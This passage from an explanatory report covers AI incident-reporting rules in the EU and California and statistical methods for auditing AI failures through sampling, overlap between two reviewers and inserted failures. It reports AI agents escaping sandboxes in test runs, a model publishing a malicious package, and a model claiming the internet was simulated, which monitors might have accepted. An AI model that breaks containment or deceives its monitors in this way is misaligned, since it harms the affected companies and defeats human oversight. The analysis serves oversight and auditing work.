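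Data protection law makes the victim responsible for part of the reporting, and in that case the victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that the duty to report a breach of personal data is the same whether or not a human carried out the attack.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result. The companies can count only the incidents they have found. An open letter in the same newsletter urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their evaluation results.

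### California's narrower rule

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois define the term the same way.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The required harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

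Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets all of these conditions. It injured nobody, it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI, and the link to a future catastrophe is remote. Anthropic's break-ins would probably raise the same doubts. A developer may also need to investigate an incident thoroughly to decide whether it shows a greater risk, although one purpose of a report is to start such an investigation.

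| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm that a provider links to its high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Harm that nobody connects with the system, or that several systems cause together |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the code of practice | Misbehaviour without measurable harm; possibly tests of unreleased models |
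| California's SB 53 | Injury, death or catastrophic damage, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Break-ins that injure nobody; wrong advice and discrimination |

All three rules depend on the company noticing the failure, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments turn up, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it has an incentive to assess less. They suggest regular reports on unreleased models as one remedy.

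### What a clean random sample shows

A company can estimate its failure rate without relying on reports by drawing cases at random and checking each one, whether or not anyone complained. If a share p of all cases are failures, the chance that n random cases include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

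p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 1,000 random answers from a chatbot contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day might then produce up to 3,000 failures a day.

The 3/n bound assumes that reviewers detect every failure in the sample. If they detect only a share s, and the failure rate is p, the chance of finding a failure in a random case is ps, and the bound becomes 3/(ns). With s at 50%, the same sample of 1,000 with no detected failures allows a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that a share of 50% or less is realistic for some tasks.

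The cases also have to be independent. A thousand answers from one afternoon provide little information about a fault that affects other servers or begins the next day.

### Six runs in 141,006

Random samples are poor at finding rare failures, such as the six break-ins among the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review. If Anthropic had instead read 1,000 of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

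1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%

The other 96% of such samples would have been clean. By the rule above, a clean sample would have been consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 420 affected runs. That upper limit would have been correct but of little use to the three organisations concerned.

Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs. If reviewers recognised only half of the break-ins, they would have had to read about 111,000 for the same chance of finding one. A sample that included one affected run could still miss others. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so a sample of 55,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one of those four, but only a 39% chance of including the single run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package.

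### Searching where failures are likely

A targeted search works much better when a failure is rare but leaves a known sign. In a later search, Anthropic used signs of internet access to narrow about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. The known incidents by then consisted of seven runs.

If all seven runs were among the 9.2 million, a random sample of about 3.2 million of those would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven. Without the initial search for signs of internet access, the sample would have to contain about 167 million runs, 52 times as many.

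A targeted search does not produce a failure rate, because nobody has examined the cases without the sign being searched for. An auditor can also check a random sample of those cases, but finding no failures in it provides little reassurance about rare ones. If a sample of 3,000 from the remaining 472 million transcripts contained no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts.

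Random sampling works better for common failures and for kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance what the error looks like, but the reviewers still have to recognise it when they read it.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

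If two reviewers check the same cases independently, the overlap between their findings indicates how many failures they both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 failures and the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, so the second reviewer's recall is about 60%. If 24 failures are 60% of the total, the total is 40. In general, with a and b failures found by each reviewer and m found by both, the estimate is

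N = a × b / m

Together the two found 36 different failures, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that failures the first reviewer found are no easier for the second reviewer to find than those the first reviewer missed. They usually are easier, because some failures are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose there are 60 obvious failures, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%.

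| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Found by both, on average | 48.6 | 0.4 | 49 |

The estimate is 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69. The two reviewers found 67 different failures between them, so they would conclude that about two remain, when 33 do. Shared blind spots make the reviewers' findings overlap more, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many failures are left to find.

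Two copies of the same AI model are likely to share blind spots, and so are two people who have read the same AI-written critique. Two monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning might both have accepted its claim that the internet was simulated. It would be better to pair a reviewer who reads transcripts with one who reads only network logs, because they would probably miss different things. But if each specialises in failures that the other can't find, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. False alarms raised by only one reviewer have the same effect.

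This method would greatly underestimate the number of failures if it were applied to incident databases by counting the incidents that appear in both the AIID and another collection. As *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes, the collections rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, so they all tend to miss failures that those sources don't cover.

### Inserting failures on purpose

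An auditor can measure reviewers' recall by mixing known failures into their normal work without telling them which ones. Suppose an auditor adds 50 transcripts of staged break-ins to 1,000 real transcripts chosen at random. The reviewers find 40 of the 50 staged break-ins and no real ones. Their estimated recall is 80%, so the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.38%. With only 50 staged cases, recall could plausibly be as low as 67%, so a cautious auditor would report 0.45%.

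As with behaviours that researchers plant in models, the result depends on how closely the inserted failures resemble real ones. Reviewers might find most staged break-ins in which the model says openly that its target is real, but miss a case like Mythos 5's. The measured recall would then be too high and the bound too low. The auditor can reduce this problem by inserting several kinds of failure and calculating recall separately for each.

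Inserted failures are particularly useful when reviewers have a blind spot, because the auditor knows that an inserted answer is wrong even if it looks right to every reviewer. If reviewers approve all 50 inserted answers of some kind, their recall for that kind is close to zero, and earlier samples in which they found no failures provide almost no evidence of how common that kind is.

In that situation a larger sample doesn't help. As s approaches zero, the bound 3/(ns) grows without limit, and reading all 141,006 transcripts would be no better than reading ten. A second reviewer with the same blind spot would miss the same failures, and a targeted search requires someone to know what sign to look for. The reviewers need different evidence, such as a network log to compare with the transcript, a blood culture that the doctors never ordered, or a later interview with the person who took the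 advice. An auditor can insert only failures that someone knows how to construct, so the test can't measure recall for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.
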